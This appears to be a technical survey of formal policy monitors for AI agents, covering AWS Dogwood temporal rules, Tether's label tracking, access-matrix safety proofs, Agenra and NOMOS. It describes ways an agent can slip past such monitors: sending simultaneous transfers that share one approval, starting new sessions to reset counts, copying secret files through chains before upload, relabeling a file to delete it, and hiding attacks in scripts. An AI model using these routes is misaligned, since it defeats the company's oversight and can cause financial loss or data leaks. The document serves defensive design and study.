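### Three transfers under one cap

A limit can work or fail depending on whether its rule uses request or response events. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which an agent may transfer at most $5,000 and sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. One version of the rule sums the amounts in request events, including the current one. Another sums the amounts in response events and, we assume, adds the amount of the current request.

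| Rule and timing | Total at 1st decision | At 2nd | At 3rd | Money transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, in either case | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000, denied | $4,000 |
| Responses, one transfer after another | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000, denied | $4,000 |
| Responses, all three at once | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 |

The two rules agree when the agent waits for each transfer to finish, so a test that runs one call at a time would not find the fault. When all three transfers arrive together, none has produced a response yet, so the second rule counts only the current $2,000 each time. The request rule works because AWS's gateway handles only one authorization at a time within a session. Even simultaneous calls are therefore processed in order, and each decision includes the earlier requests.

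Counting requests can instead overstate the total. If the first transfer fails because the account is empty, its $2,000 still counts and the third transfer is denied, although only $2,000 has moved. For a spending cap, this is better than undercounting. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends counting attempts for caps and rate limits, and outcomes for prerequisites. R5 follows this advice. Its limit counts requests, but its approval must be a response. Otherwise, an agent could ask for approval and delete the database before anyone had answered.

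Single-use approvals are harder to enforce. A rule in AWS's documentation permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval. The rule has to refer to completed transfers because, as with Delete(logs) above, the current request would otherwise block itself. But then two simultaneous transfers can share one approval, since neither has completed when the gateway decides on the other. AWS advises developers to wait for each response before sending a dependent request. This is reasonable advice for an application, but an agent under attack can't be relied on to follow it.

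AWS's pages are inconsistent about whether denied calls count as requests. The event definitions provide a request event only for authorized requests, but the post on natural-language authoring includes denied attempts too. In the five-event trace, R5 denied the deletions of sales and test because they lacked a valid approval. If a person now approves the deletion of test and builder tries again, the new attempt is builder's second countable request under the event definitions but its fourth under the post's definition, which would exceed the limit. A company should test whether its gateway counts denied calls before relying on a count.

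Some thresholds apply to the number of people instead of the number of events. AWS's documentation warns that `count` does not distinguish two approvals by different people from two by the same person. According to InfoQ, the open-source language has an operator that counts distinct values, which a two-person rule needs.

### Deciding one request and comparing two rules

The monitor decides a request by evaluating the temporal conditions on a finite list of past events. This always finishes, but the time can grow with the list. AWS's *Temporal policies* limits each policy engine to 25 temporal policies, each policy to three temporal operators and each time window to 24 hours. An agent that makes one successful call a second produces 172,800 request and response events in a day. With all 75 operators in use, a monitor that scanned the whole list for each operator would make about 13 million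 comparisons before each call. A better monitor would store, for instance, only the latest approval for each database and look it up in a single step.

Policy analysis has to consider every possible list of events, of any length. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions, and that AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. A company that adds R5 to its Cedar policy therefore can no longer use a solver to check whether an edit to the policy allows anything new.

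Some of the analysis would still work after the translation to context fields. A solver could treat t1 and t2 as unknown Boolean values, and whatever it proved for all their values would be true for all histories. But it would also raise false alarms. For example, shortening the approval window from an hour to 30 minutes can only make the rule stricter. The solver would treat the two windows as unrelated fields, so it would consider the impossible case in which an approval occurred in the past 30 minutes but not in the past hour.

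For simple temporal conditions, a complete analysis is possible in principle. Take two policies whose conditions use `formerly` and `since` without nesting, and in which each operator compares single events with the current request. Suppose the policies disagree about some request after a long trace. Most of the trace is irrelevant to the disagreement:

1. For each `formerly` that is true, keep one matching event. For each `formerly` that is false, keep nothing, because removing events cannot create a match.
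2. For each `since` that is true, keep the event that started it, such as the approval. If a `since` is false because later events used up every approval, keep the last of those events.
3. Delete all other past events. Every condition has the same value as before, so the policies still disagree.

If the two policies contain k operators between them, a solver therefore only has to look for a disagreement involving at most k past events. It can represent each event by unknown fields and an unknown time, which produces the kind of question that Cedar's solver already handles. With the 30-minute rule, it would look for an approval that is both at most 30 minutes old and more than 60 minutes old, and find none. A count with a fixed threshold, such as "more than three", adds at most four events. So for order, prerequisites and simple counts, including R5, what is missing is a tool. The argument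 does not cover running totals. The solver would also consider any past events, including some that the policies themselves would have prevented, so it could report differences that never arise in practice.

In the full logic, where quantifiers can be nested freely, no tool can always tell whether some trace makes a temporal formula true. This follows from Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no program can decide, for every first-order formula, whether it is true in some finite interpretation. A trace can record any finite relation, one pair at a time, so a formula about a relation R can be turned into a temporal one by replacing R(x, y) with "R(x, y) occurred earlier". A tool that could decide every temporal formula would therefore solve Trakhtenbrot's problem. Dogwood uses only a subset of the logic, and whether comparison is decidable for the whole subset depends on how much nesting it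 allows. InfoQ attributes the loss to a lack of support in the tools, not to a proof that support is impossible.

AWS's sample bank policy contains two mistakes that a solver could find. One rule should stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact with a human advisor. The published version permits trades *unless* the advisor interacted with the agent in the past 15 minutes, which has the opposite effect. A solver could find this mistake by looking for a permitted trade without recent contact. The other mistake involves a $60,000 cap on all trades in a session, which is a condition on only one permit rule. A separate permit rule allows any trade that follows a recent price lookup, and one matching permit rule is enough, so an agent with a fresh price can trade past the cap. A solver could find this by checking whether the price rule permits anything that the cap excludes.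 A check against the schema would not reveal either mistake, because both rules are well-formed.

Other developers want policies that can depend on history and still be analyzed. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives both decidable comparison of policies and "a path to temporal policies" as reasons for adopting Cedar in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents. Dogwood currently supports temporal conditions, but it does not offer decidable comparison for policies that use them. On December 1, 2026, AWS itself announced Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to verify that agents stay within a company's rules (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*).

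### Limits that end with the session

In AWS's service, a temporal condition covers only events from the current session, which is a series of calls with the same session ID and user identity. The caller chooses the session ID, and a new ID starts with an empty history. R5's permit rule needs a past approval, so the request is denied if the history is empty. But the forbid rule's count of past deletions also resets, so the agent can delete three more databases before that rule blocks it. AWS acknowledges this in its documentation and describes rate limits as a way to shape behavior in a cooperative session, not as a security control against a caller who chooses the session ID.

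If the application sets the session ID and the agent cannot change it, the agent has no direct way to reset its count. But the count also restarts with each new session. An application may start a new session for each conversation, and the service ends every active session on a policy engine whenever an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy there. AWS recommends short sessions because simultaneous calls in one session have to wait for each other's authorization, but a limit of three deletions a day requires a session that lasts at least a day. A weekly limit is impossible because no window may exceed 24 hours.

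A temporal policy also cannot pool actions from several sessions. For example, AWS says such a policy cannot enforce a limit of ten transfers per customer per day across all of that customer's simultaneous sessions. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes separate rate limits in the same gateway that cover all of a user's tools and agents. These limits use windows of a second or a minute, so they stop an agent stuck in a loop but not one that deletes four databases over the course of a day.

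The older arrangement is therefore safer for R5's daily limit. The database service keeps a permanent count for the whole company, and the application passes that count to Cedar as `deletions_today`. The service has to update the count when it authorizes a deletion, not when the deletion finishes, or it will repeat the mistake from the example of the three transfers. The approval can stay in Dogwood, because losing it only causes a denial.

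A company that runs Dogwood itself could keep longer histories, but it would have to build a reliable event log. According to InfoQ, the requirements in AWS's repository include trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers. AWS offers its open-source interpreter for testing, not for production. It has also put Dogwood into Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that checks what an agent has already done before it runs commands, code or API calls. *Strands Box* (Zorz, 2026) gives an overview.

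### Following the data instead of the events

A common rule for agents is "no outside messages after reading confidential data". In Dogwood, a forbid rule on the messaging tool can test whether an earlier call returned a confidential record. Such a rule is easy to write but blocks too much. Once builder reads one confidential record, it cannot send any outside message until the window or the session ends, even a message unrelated to the record.

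A more precise rule would forbid only messages that contain the confidential data, but to enforce it the monitor has to track where the data went. *Tether*, a monitor by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, illustrates this with three commands. An agent uploads a harmless file, report.txt. It copies servers.csv, a sensitive list of a company's servers, over report.txt, then uploads report.txt again. The first and third commands are identical, but the monitor should allow the first and block the third.

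An event rule could forbid uploading a file if an earlier event copied servers.csv to it. The agent can get around this rule by copying servers.csv to tmp.csv, copying tmp.csv to report.txt, and uploading report.txt. A second rule could cover two copies in a row, and a third could cover three. But a chain can have any length, and as with R4, a formula without recursion can only cover a fixed number of steps. If each copy takes one operator, a rule within AWS's limit of three operators can cover at most three copies. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes Dogwood as tracking data over only a limited number of steps.

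Information-flow control avoids the chain by attaching a label to each file or value and updating it with every action. Tether's labels for confidentiality are

Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret

The monitor stores a label σ(f) for each file f and a label T for everything the model has read so far. With max for the stricter of two labels, the main updates (slightly simplified) are

- reading f: T becomes max(T, σ(f))
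- writing to f from the model's context: σ(f) becomes max(σ(f), T)
- copying f to g: σ(g) becomes σ(f)

The agent may upload f to an outside site only if max(T, σ(f)) is Public. When the agent copies servers.csv to tmp.csv, and tmp.csv to report.txt, each copy keeps the label Sensitive, so the monitor denies an upload of report.txt. One rule covers chains of any length because each label summarizes the relevant history. Copying a file with a command does not change T, since the contents never enter the model's context, so the agent can still upload other files that are Public.

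If the model does read the sensitive file, the advantage shrinks. Nobody can tell which of its later words depend on what it read, so T stays at Sensitive and the monitor blocks all uploads to outside sites, just as the event rule did. Systems such as CaMeL reduce this problem by having one model write a program from the user's request before any untrusted data arrive. The labels then follow the program's variables instead of the model's whole context. But according to Sistla and colleagues, earlier systems that pass labels between tool calls assume the effect of each tool is known in advance, which is not true of a shell command.

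Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back its network traffic. From these records it infers actions such as "copy" and "upload", and it makes the changes permanent only if the policy permits every action. This also addresses the run_command problem from Section 5, because the monitor observes what a script does instead of having to predict it. The inference is cautious, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them.

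Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of coding agents from two benchmarks and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless sessions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

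Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose behavior the command line does not reveal. Tether's perfect score covers only sessions in which it can trace and model every action. This rules out background processes and database queries, although a stricter policy can block those altogether. The researchers counted 28.2% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other as beyond any formal monitor, because someone would have to judge the content, for example whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. They also refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions, so it may perform worse on unfamiliar tasks.

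The replay does not measure task success either, because a live agent might find another way after a denial, or give up. Of the 74 harmless sessions that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, where a denial is arguably correct. Another 17 came from commands such as a text search through all folders, which opens secret files along with everything else. Tether must then treat the contents of those files as having reached the model.

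Labels cannot replace event histories, because a label records where data came from, not when or how often something happened. Tether could not enforce R5's time limit or count, and Sistla and colleagues name action counts and rate limits like Dogwood's as a possible extension. Unlike Dogwood, Tether can prove that a policy keeps a given property over traces of any length (Section 8).

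## Proving that no allowed sequence ends badly

Suppose the company adds a rule that an agent may change the label of any file in its project. Agents may still delete only temporary files. Builder's task is to free disk space, and the largest file, sales.csv, is labeled "permanent". Builder asks to delete it, and the monitor refuses. Builder then relabels the file as temporary, which the new rule allows, and asks again, and R1 now permits the deletion.

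Each step obeyed the policy. The Cedar analyses in Section 4 would not find the problem, because they examine one request at a time. A solver searching for a permitted deletion of a permanent file would correctly find none, since sales.csv is temporary by the time builder deletes it. But the company wants no agent ever to delete a file that was permanent at the start. A temporal rule in Dogwood could block deletions that follow a relabeling, but only if the rule's author has already thought of this sequence. An analysis that finds such sequences has to track how allowed actions change the facts that later decisions depend on.

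### The access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave this question its classic form. In their model, the state of a system is an access matrix with a row for each subject (such as a running program) and a column for each object (files and the subjects themselves). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object, such as "read" or "own".

Commands change the matrix. Each command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. An operation can add a right to a cell, delete one, or create or destroy a subject or object. A command can test that a right is present, but not that it is absent.

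The relabeling example needs two commands. If we treat files as a special kind of subject, as Harrison and colleagues do to model UNIX, a file's label can be a right that the file has to itself:

```
command relabel(a, f)
  if work in (a, f)
  then enter temporary into (f, f)

command allow_deletion(a, f)
  if work in (a, f) and temporary in (f, f)
  then enter delete into (a, f)
```

At the start, builder has the "work" right on sales.csv, and the file is not temporary. The safety problem is to decide whether some sequence of commands can enter a given right into a cell that did not contain it before. Running relabel and then allow_deletion gives builder the right to delete sales.csv, so the system is unsafe for that right.

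Many systems are unsafe in this sense for harmless reasons, since even an owner sharing a file enters a right into a new cell. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether a system is safe. A company could remove its human users and check what the agents can do by themselves.

### A computer made of access rights

No program can answer the safety question for every system. The proof uses an access matrix to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of states. Earlier work had proved that no program can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach a particular final state.

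The subjects s₁, s₂, s₃, … represent the cells of the tape, and each subject owns the next, which keeps them in order. A cell's symbol is a right that its subject has to itself. The machine's current state is another such right, held by the subject at the head's position. Suppose the machine, on reading X in state q, must write Y, change to state p and move one cell left. The matching command applies to two neighboring subjects, the second of which holds both q and X. It deletes these two rights, then gives Y to the second subject and p to the first.

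If the head moves beyond the last cell used so far, another command creates a new subject and makes the previous subject its owner. At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix follows the machine's computation step by step. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. A program that answered every safety question could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state.

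Harrison and colleagues add that safety can be undecidable even for a single fixed set of commands, because the commands can imitate a machine that runs any program written on its tape. A designer therefore can't always expect to find a checking method that works for their own system.

### Restrictions that make safety decidable

The command that imitates a move carries out four operations at once. If every command carries out only one, as in the relabeling example, safety is decidable. A command can then no longer create a subject and give it rights in the same step. New subjects start out without rights and are interchangeable, so an attack never needs more than one of them. With g kinds of right, |S| subjects and |O| objects, Harrison and colleagues conclude that the shortest attack needs at most

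g(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1

commands before the one that leaks the right. For builder and sales.csv, with three kinds of right, that is 28, and a program can try every sequence up to that length. For a fixed set of commands, a better algorithm takes polynomial time. If the commands are part of the input, deciding whether the system is unsafe is NP-complete.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found an error in this proof. Under the 1976 definition, a system is also unsafe if a subject loses a right and later regains it, and the proof overlooked this case. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof with a somewhat larger bound, and the problem is still NP-complete. The original argument is correct under the definition they prefer, which counts only rights in cells that did not contain them at the start.

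Other restrictions help less. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes that safety remains undecidable even if commands cannot delete anything. Without commands that create subjects or objects, there are only finitely many possible matrices, so safety is decidable. But Harrison and colleagues show that the problem is then as hard as any solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the known algorithms for such problems take exponential time. If a company limits the number of sub-agents, safety therefore becomes decidable, but checking it may still take too long to be practical.

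The one-operation class is too narrow for most real systems, as its inventors admit. Even creating a file usually takes a second operation to record its owner. Appointing a sub-agent and giving it permissions also takes more than one operation. Some specific designs are much easier to check. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* mentions a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also from 1976, whose safety a program can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

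### A policy in a changing environment

In the access matrix, the commands contain both the rules and the program's behavior, but an agent's policy is usually separate from the application it controls. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) keeps this separation. The policy is a set of Datalog rules that derive permissions and denials from facts. The environment is a state machine in which each state is a set of facts and each transition is an event that changes them. Some events are actions that need permission, while others, such as the start of a new phase, happen regardless of the policy.

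A program combines the two in three steps:

1. It evaluates the policy in every state.
2. It removes the transitions for actions that the policy denies. If the policy neither permits nor denies an action, the application's default applies.
3. It removes the states that no remaining path reaches.

For the relabeling example with one file, the environment has three states, in which sales.csv is permanent, temporary or gone. Let WasPermanent(f) be a fact that no event changes. The company then asks whether any reachable state satisfies

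∃a∃f (WasPermanent(f) ∧ Permitted(a, delete, f))

The formula is false at first and true after the relabeling, so the program reports the path. If the company lets agents relabel only files they created, step 2 removes the transition to "temporary", and no reachable state satisfies the formula.

Dougherty and colleagues call this analysis goal reachability. For a fixed goal, its running time is polynomial in the number of states and the number of objects in each state. The analysis is decidable because the program checks the formula in a given finite environment. Determining whether a temporal formula is true in every possible environment is undecidable even for very small fragments of first-order temporal logic.

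Their second analysis compares two policies only in states that can occur under the first. The second policy contains the first if, in each of these states, it permits everything the first permits and denies only what the first denies. Suppose one rule lets conference reviewers read a paper's scores after they submit their own review, and its replacement lets them read the scores if they are assigned to the paper. Neither condition logically implies the other, but if the conference software accepts reviews only from assigned reviewers, the new rule permits everything the old one did.

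Shmueli's result from Section 6, that no program can compare every pair of recursive Datalog policies, does not prevent the comparison here, because there are only finitely many sets of facts to consider. The algorithm first tries a quick comparison of the rules alone and examines the states only if that fails. If the second policy does not contain the first, the algorithm can return a request on which they differ and the events that lead to it.

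The difficulty is the environment, which somebody has to build and which quickly becomes large. Twenty files with four possible labels each already produce about 10¹² states. Dougherty and colleagues expect a finite model to include every set of facts that the real application can reach, and possibly some that it cannot. An "unreachable" result is therefore reliable, but a reported path may be impossible in practice.

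### Tether: one argument for every trace

Induction can cover infinitely many states without listing them. Sistla and colleagues use it to verify policies for Tether, the monitor from Section 7 that attaches labels to files. Tether's policy state consists of the label T for what the model has read, the map σ that labels files, network addresses and attributes such as a file's size, and the agent's privilege level (user or administrator). Each label combines one of the four confidentiality levels with a mark for trusted or untrusted data. Tether describes an agent's behavior with eleven abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload, and each action changes the state in a fixed way. A denied action changes nothing. No action relabels a file directly, so an agent can affect labels only by moving, writing or deleting data.

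To check a policy, its author writes a bad-state query, which names the policy, the possible starting states and the states that must never occur. For example, the author can start from any state in which T is at most Sensitive and call a state bad if T is Secret. The query is safe if no sequence of allowed actions, however long, leads to a bad state. For Tether's benchmark policy, the argument goes as follows:

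1. Before the first action, T is at most Sensitive by assumption.
2. Suppose T is at most Sensitive after some number of actions. Only two of the eleven actions can change T, namely reading a resource and receiving data from the network. Both replace T with the stricter of T and the label of the new data. The policy allows them only if that label is at most Sensitive, so T stays at most Sensitive.
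3. The other nine actions leave T as it was.

T is therefore at most Sensitive after every action, whatever the length of the trace and the number of files.

A language model tries to write such a proof in Lean, and Lean checks every step. The model can also propose a sequence of actions that ends in a bad state, and Lean can confirm that it does. Lean rejects faulty proofs and false counterexamples, so the model's mistakes do no harm. Each of these proofs is about one particular policy, whereas the proofs in SymCert show that Cedar's analyzer is correct.

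Sistla and colleagues used this method to prove seven properties of their 24-rule benchmark policy, for every starting state and every trace length. Under the policy, Secret data never enters the model's context or leaves the local network, and Sensitive data can leave it only for the application's own services. Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, it can neither raise its privileges nor change protected files other than caches. Protected system files without an exemption never change. The last two properties concern lists of blocked and permitted hosts. A language model helped to write the policy, and the researchers rechecked the properties each time the policy changed.

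The properties about secret data refer to the labels that data had at the start. If they referred only to current labels, they could hold even if an agent relabeled a secret file as public and then uploaded it. The stronger version is harder to prove because the induction must also show, roughly, that data keep their label wherever the agent copies them.

All these proofs are about abstract actions, so they cannot reveal errors in the program that infers those actions from a command's requests to the operating system. Sistla and colleagues tested this program with randomly generated file operations whose correct interpretation they knew. They also had a language model attack the monitor in ten tasks. The success rate of these attacks fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether, as the researchers fixed gaps such as a failure to track hard links, which are additional names for the same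 file.

A company must also trust the operating system, the disposable copy of the file system, the network proxy, Lean itself and the starting labels. If a secret file matches none of the company's labeling patterns, it starts as Public, and the theorem does not protect it.

### Agenra: permissions that run out

Tether does not count actions. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) study permissions with a limited number of uses. With such permissions, even making a policy more generous can break a task. Suppose an agent should delete objects A and B once each. The policy lists two single-use permissions, the first for deleting B and the second for deleting A. An editor then widens the first to cover either object.

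| Sequence of deletions | Original policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| A, then B | Allowed | B denied |
| A, then A again | Second deletion denied | Allowed |

The monitor always uses the first matching permission that has uses left, so under the widened policy, deleting A uses up the only permission that covers B. A better selection rule would not always help. If one permission covers A or B and the other covers A or C, the monitor has to use one of them when the agent deletes A, before the agent requests B or C, and that may be the one the next deletion needs.

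In the Agenra language, an application declares its tools, the sensitivity of its data, and a contract that sets which actions may affect which resources and how often. The main example is an agent that should send Alice the public fields of a private report, once. The contract requires her address to come from a designated directory lookup and the message text to come from a tool called Sanitize, which removes the private fields. Each action needs a permission on both the user's list and the application's list. The monitor deducts a use before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails.

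A compiled Lean program makes the decisions, and Shivakumar and colleagues prove properties of the functions it runs. They show that the monitor enforces the rules about where an argument comes from, and that the finite use limits hold. Under further assumptions, confidential data can reach an outside recipient only through a trusted tool such as Sanitize. Sanitize relabels its output as Public, so if it leaves a private field in the text, the monitor lets that field through.

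The central theorem concerns policy edits that preserve an application's workflows. An edit does this if every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed is still allowed under the new one, given the same results from the tools. The proof relates the use counters of the two policies. Whenever the old permissions have enough uses left for a call, the new ones must too, and the counters must still be related after the call. Raising a limit satisfies this, because each permission always has at least as many uses left as its old counterpart. For less obvious edits, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it.

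An edit that preserves every old workflow can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on messages to Alice from one to two also lets the agent send the report twice. Agenra therefore has a separate search for forbidden sequences up to a chosen length. It also looks for a useful sequence, since a policy that denies everything is safe but useless, and it reports "inconclusive" if it runs out of time or memory. For the report example, a search of up to six events visited 66,575 nodes in 0.8 seconds, while a search of up to eight visited 12.3 million in 154 seconds.

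Shivakumar and colleagues tested the checks for edits on 51 revisions they wrote themselves. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. They also tested a real change to Dyad, an open-source app builder, which raised its free-message limit from five to ten. Agenra certified the change, but the result applies only to successful messages because Dyad refunds failed ones and Agenra does not. It is still unknown how often real edits are of a kind that Agenra can certify.

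The experiments with live agents provide little evidence for Agenra in particular. Without a guard, attacks caused 15 unauthorized messages in 20 runs with a Qwen model and one in 20 runs with a Hermes model. Agenra prevented all of them, but so did a simple hand-written guard. Under attack, the Qwen agent completed only 5 of 20 tasks and the Hermes agent only 10, with or without a guard. In tests with Claude models on GitHub tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard.

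These agent tests used an earlier policy without the rule about Sanitize. In a replay of the recorded calls, that policy allowed five messages that the handwritten guard rejected because their text came from elsewhere. The monitor enforced the policy correctly, but the policy was incomplete. Agenra also relies on Python code that translates the policy and runs the tools, and on the application's description of what each tool does. In one test, a tool deleted more than its description stated, and the monitor allowed the extra deletion. The proofs also assume that the agent makes one call at a time.

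### Proof search instead of a decidable fragment

If a language model can find a proof about a particular policy and Lean can check it, a designer might see less reason to restrict the policy language, since a company needs a proof only for its own policy. Harrison and colleagues made a similar point about their own result. No program can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is not.

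A proof can also be more practical than a decision procedure. With a fixed list of files, Tether has finitely many states, so an exhaustive search would eventually answer any bad-state query. But 30 files with eight possible content labels each can be labeled in about 10²⁷ ways, even if we ignore their other attributes. The induction above takes a few lines for any number of files.

Proof search can end with neither a proof nor a counterexample, and then the company has learned nothing about whether the policy is safe. Better language models will make this rarer but cannot eliminate it. Suppose every safe access-matrix system had a Lean proof of its safety. A program could then alternate between checking possible proofs and possible attacks until it found one that worked. This would decide the safety problem, which Harrison and colleagues proved impossible. So, as long as only true statements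 can be proved in Lean, some safe systems have no Lean proof of their safety.

Long proofs are a problem even where safety is decidable. If every command carries out one operation, an unsafe system always has a short proof that it is unsafe, namely the list of commands that leads to the leak. Harrison and colleagues thought that safe systems probably do not always have short proofs of safety, in which case a language model could not always find one.

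This matters most when somebody edits a policy. Cedar's analyses always finish in principle, and for small policies they usually take milliseconds. With proof search, an edit may invalidate the old proof without making the policy unsafe. If the search for a new proof fails, the company must either reject an edit that may be harmless or use the edited policy without the guarantee. Sistla and colleagues do not report how many attempts their proofs took or how often the search failed, so it is hard to judge how often a company would face this choice.

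Proof search also cannot replace a restricted language inside the monitor, which has to answer each request quickly. While an agent is running, Tether and Agenra only compare labels, look up names in lists, check where data came from and count uses. These simple conditions make the proofs easier too. In the induction for Tether, the important step was comparing two labels. If conditions could be arbitrary first-order formulas, that step could be as hard as proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A company can therefore keep the conditions simple and use proof search for questions about long sequences.

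Somebody also has to choose the right statement to prove. For the relabeling policy, Lean would accept a proof that no agent deletes a file while its label is "permanent". That statement is true, but builder can still delete sales.csv after its label changes.

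## Translating written rules and finding the errors

The checks in the previous sections are useful only if the formal policy means what its authors intended. Even a short English rule can have more than one formal version. Halpern and Weissman translate "only librarians may edit the on-line catalog", the ambiguous rule from Section 1, into two formulas:

∀x (¬Librarian(x) ⇒ ¬Permitted(x, edit the catalog))

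∀x (Librarian(x) ⇒ Permitted(x, edit the catalog))

The author may have meant both formulas or just the first.

Suppose the company in the running example writes "agents may delete only temporary files". In Cedar, the first formula corresponds to a rule that forbids deleting other files, and the second to a rule that permits deleting temporary ones. With only the forbid rule, agents cannot delete anything, because Cedar denies by default, and somebody would soon notice. With only the permit rule, agents can delete exactly the temporary files, just as they can with both rules. But if another team later permits agents to delete anything in its project folder, agents can delete the permanent files there, which the forbid rule would have prevented.

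Ambiguity also affects how often an agent is counted as violating a policy. The airline policy in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark from Section 1, requires the user's confirmation before the agent changes a booking. It is unclear whether one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. *NOMOS* reports that an agent without a monitor violated the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each needs its own confirmation, but in 36.8% if one confirmation can cover several.

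An early remedy was to restrict the English, as Rosetta's sentence templates for Lithium do (Section 3). This requires authors to rewrite existing documents to fit the templates. Current tools instead use a language model to translate ordinary documents.

### AWS's drafting loop

AWS's service for agents converts English rules to Cedar, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The conversion is a loop:

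1. A language model drafts Cedar policies from an administrator's description.
2. Cedar validates the draft against the schema of the agent's tools (Section 5), which catches references to tools or arguments that do not exist.
3. If the draft passes, a solver looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain an impossible condition (Section 4).
4. The model uses any errors to correct the draft.

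AWS writes that the loop makes the policies significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

A newer version translates documents into Dogwood, the temporal language from Section 7. It first splits each document into individual rules, because one sentence often contains several, and sets aside the rules that Dogwood cannot express. It returns each policy next to its source sentence so that a person can compare them.

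In one of AWS's own examples, a bank's document says, in part, "Do not initiate a transfer unless the caller's identity has been verified". The service turned this prohibition into a permit rule with verification as its condition. This rule has the same weakness as the permit rule for temporary files, because a later rule could permit transfers without verification. A forbid rule with verification as its exception would prevent this, and the service used that form for a rule on large refunds.

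AWS advises authors to make the English precise first. For example, "no more than three transfers per hour" leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each caller or each account. "Recently" needs a time window, and "more than three" and "at least three" differ by one action.

### Requirements that AWS leaves out

The service sets aside four kinds of requirement. AWS gives an example of each:

- **No particular action.** Agents should act in the customer's best financial interest. AWS says this belongs in the agent's instructions, evaluations and training.
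- **A change instead of a decision.** The bank wants to remove Social Security numbers from a dispute description before storing it. A policy engine can only allow or deny a call, so it could refuse the description but not edit it.
- **A condition the language lacks.** The bank wants to deny wire transfers on weekends and federal bank holidays. Dogwood cannot test for the day of the week and has no holiday calendar.
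- **A limit beyond one session.** This includes the daily limit on all of a customer's transfers from Section 7.

Removing these rules before translation keeps the model from turning one into a policy that passes validation but enforces a different rule. The company still has to enforce the removed rules some other way. If it builds its own Cedar requests, it can keep the weekend rule as a policy by having the application supply the type of day in each request.

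### NOMOS: rules that can never work

*NOMOS* gives the model less freedom. A person first defines a vocabulary of conditions, such as "the booking is basic economy". The three τ²-bench domains use 34 conditions in total. A program splits the written policy into clauses, and a language model matches each clause with a condition and the tools it applies to. Another program repairs or rejects faulty rules and keeps the rules that a majority of the model's five attempts agree on.

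The model translated the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocks every tool until the user is authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication. No user could then be authenticated, so every tool would stay blocked. The program detects this problem with a table of the tools that can make each condition true, and repairs the rule by exempting both lookup tools. Cedar's solver would not flag such a rule, because it would find that a request from an authenticated user is permitted. It does not check whether any sequence of calls can lead to that request.

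Other faulty rules required confirmation to look up a flight, or depended on an argument that the tool does not have. The program repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer. Merging duplicates left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A frontier model also made two of the same kinds of mistake, so the checks are still needed with a better translator. The checks test each rule separately, so two rules can still block each other.

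Some rules work but have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy says "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model produced a rule that blocks payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time they are legitimate. NOMOS looks for such errors by replaying recorded conversations of an agent that ran without a monitor. This rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully. NOMOS flags any rule that blocks at least 90% of the calls to a tool in these successful conversations, so it misses a rule that wrongly blocks half of them.

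During a conversation, the monitor takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's claims. A decision takes 3 microseconds on average. The evaluation on τ²-bench used a 26-billion-parameter open model as the agent, and a separate set of handwritten rules to count violations:

| Domain | Changes that violated the policy, without and with NOMOS | Task success, without and with NOMOS |
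|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |

Neither difference in task success is statistically significant. The estimated chance of completing an airline task three times in a row did show a statistically significant increase, from 23% to 37%. The airline agent also made 116 changes instead of 353, because the monitor refused 226 attempts.

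It is harder to tell how many refusals were wrong. In a replay, the handwritten rules also blocked all 228 refused airline calls, but this doesn't show that the refusals were correct, because two formal versions of a policy can contain the same misreading. Both sets of rules block passengers with basic-economy tickets from changing cabin while keeping their flights, which the airline's policy allows. A closer look at 43 of the refusals found at least four that were wrong for this reason.

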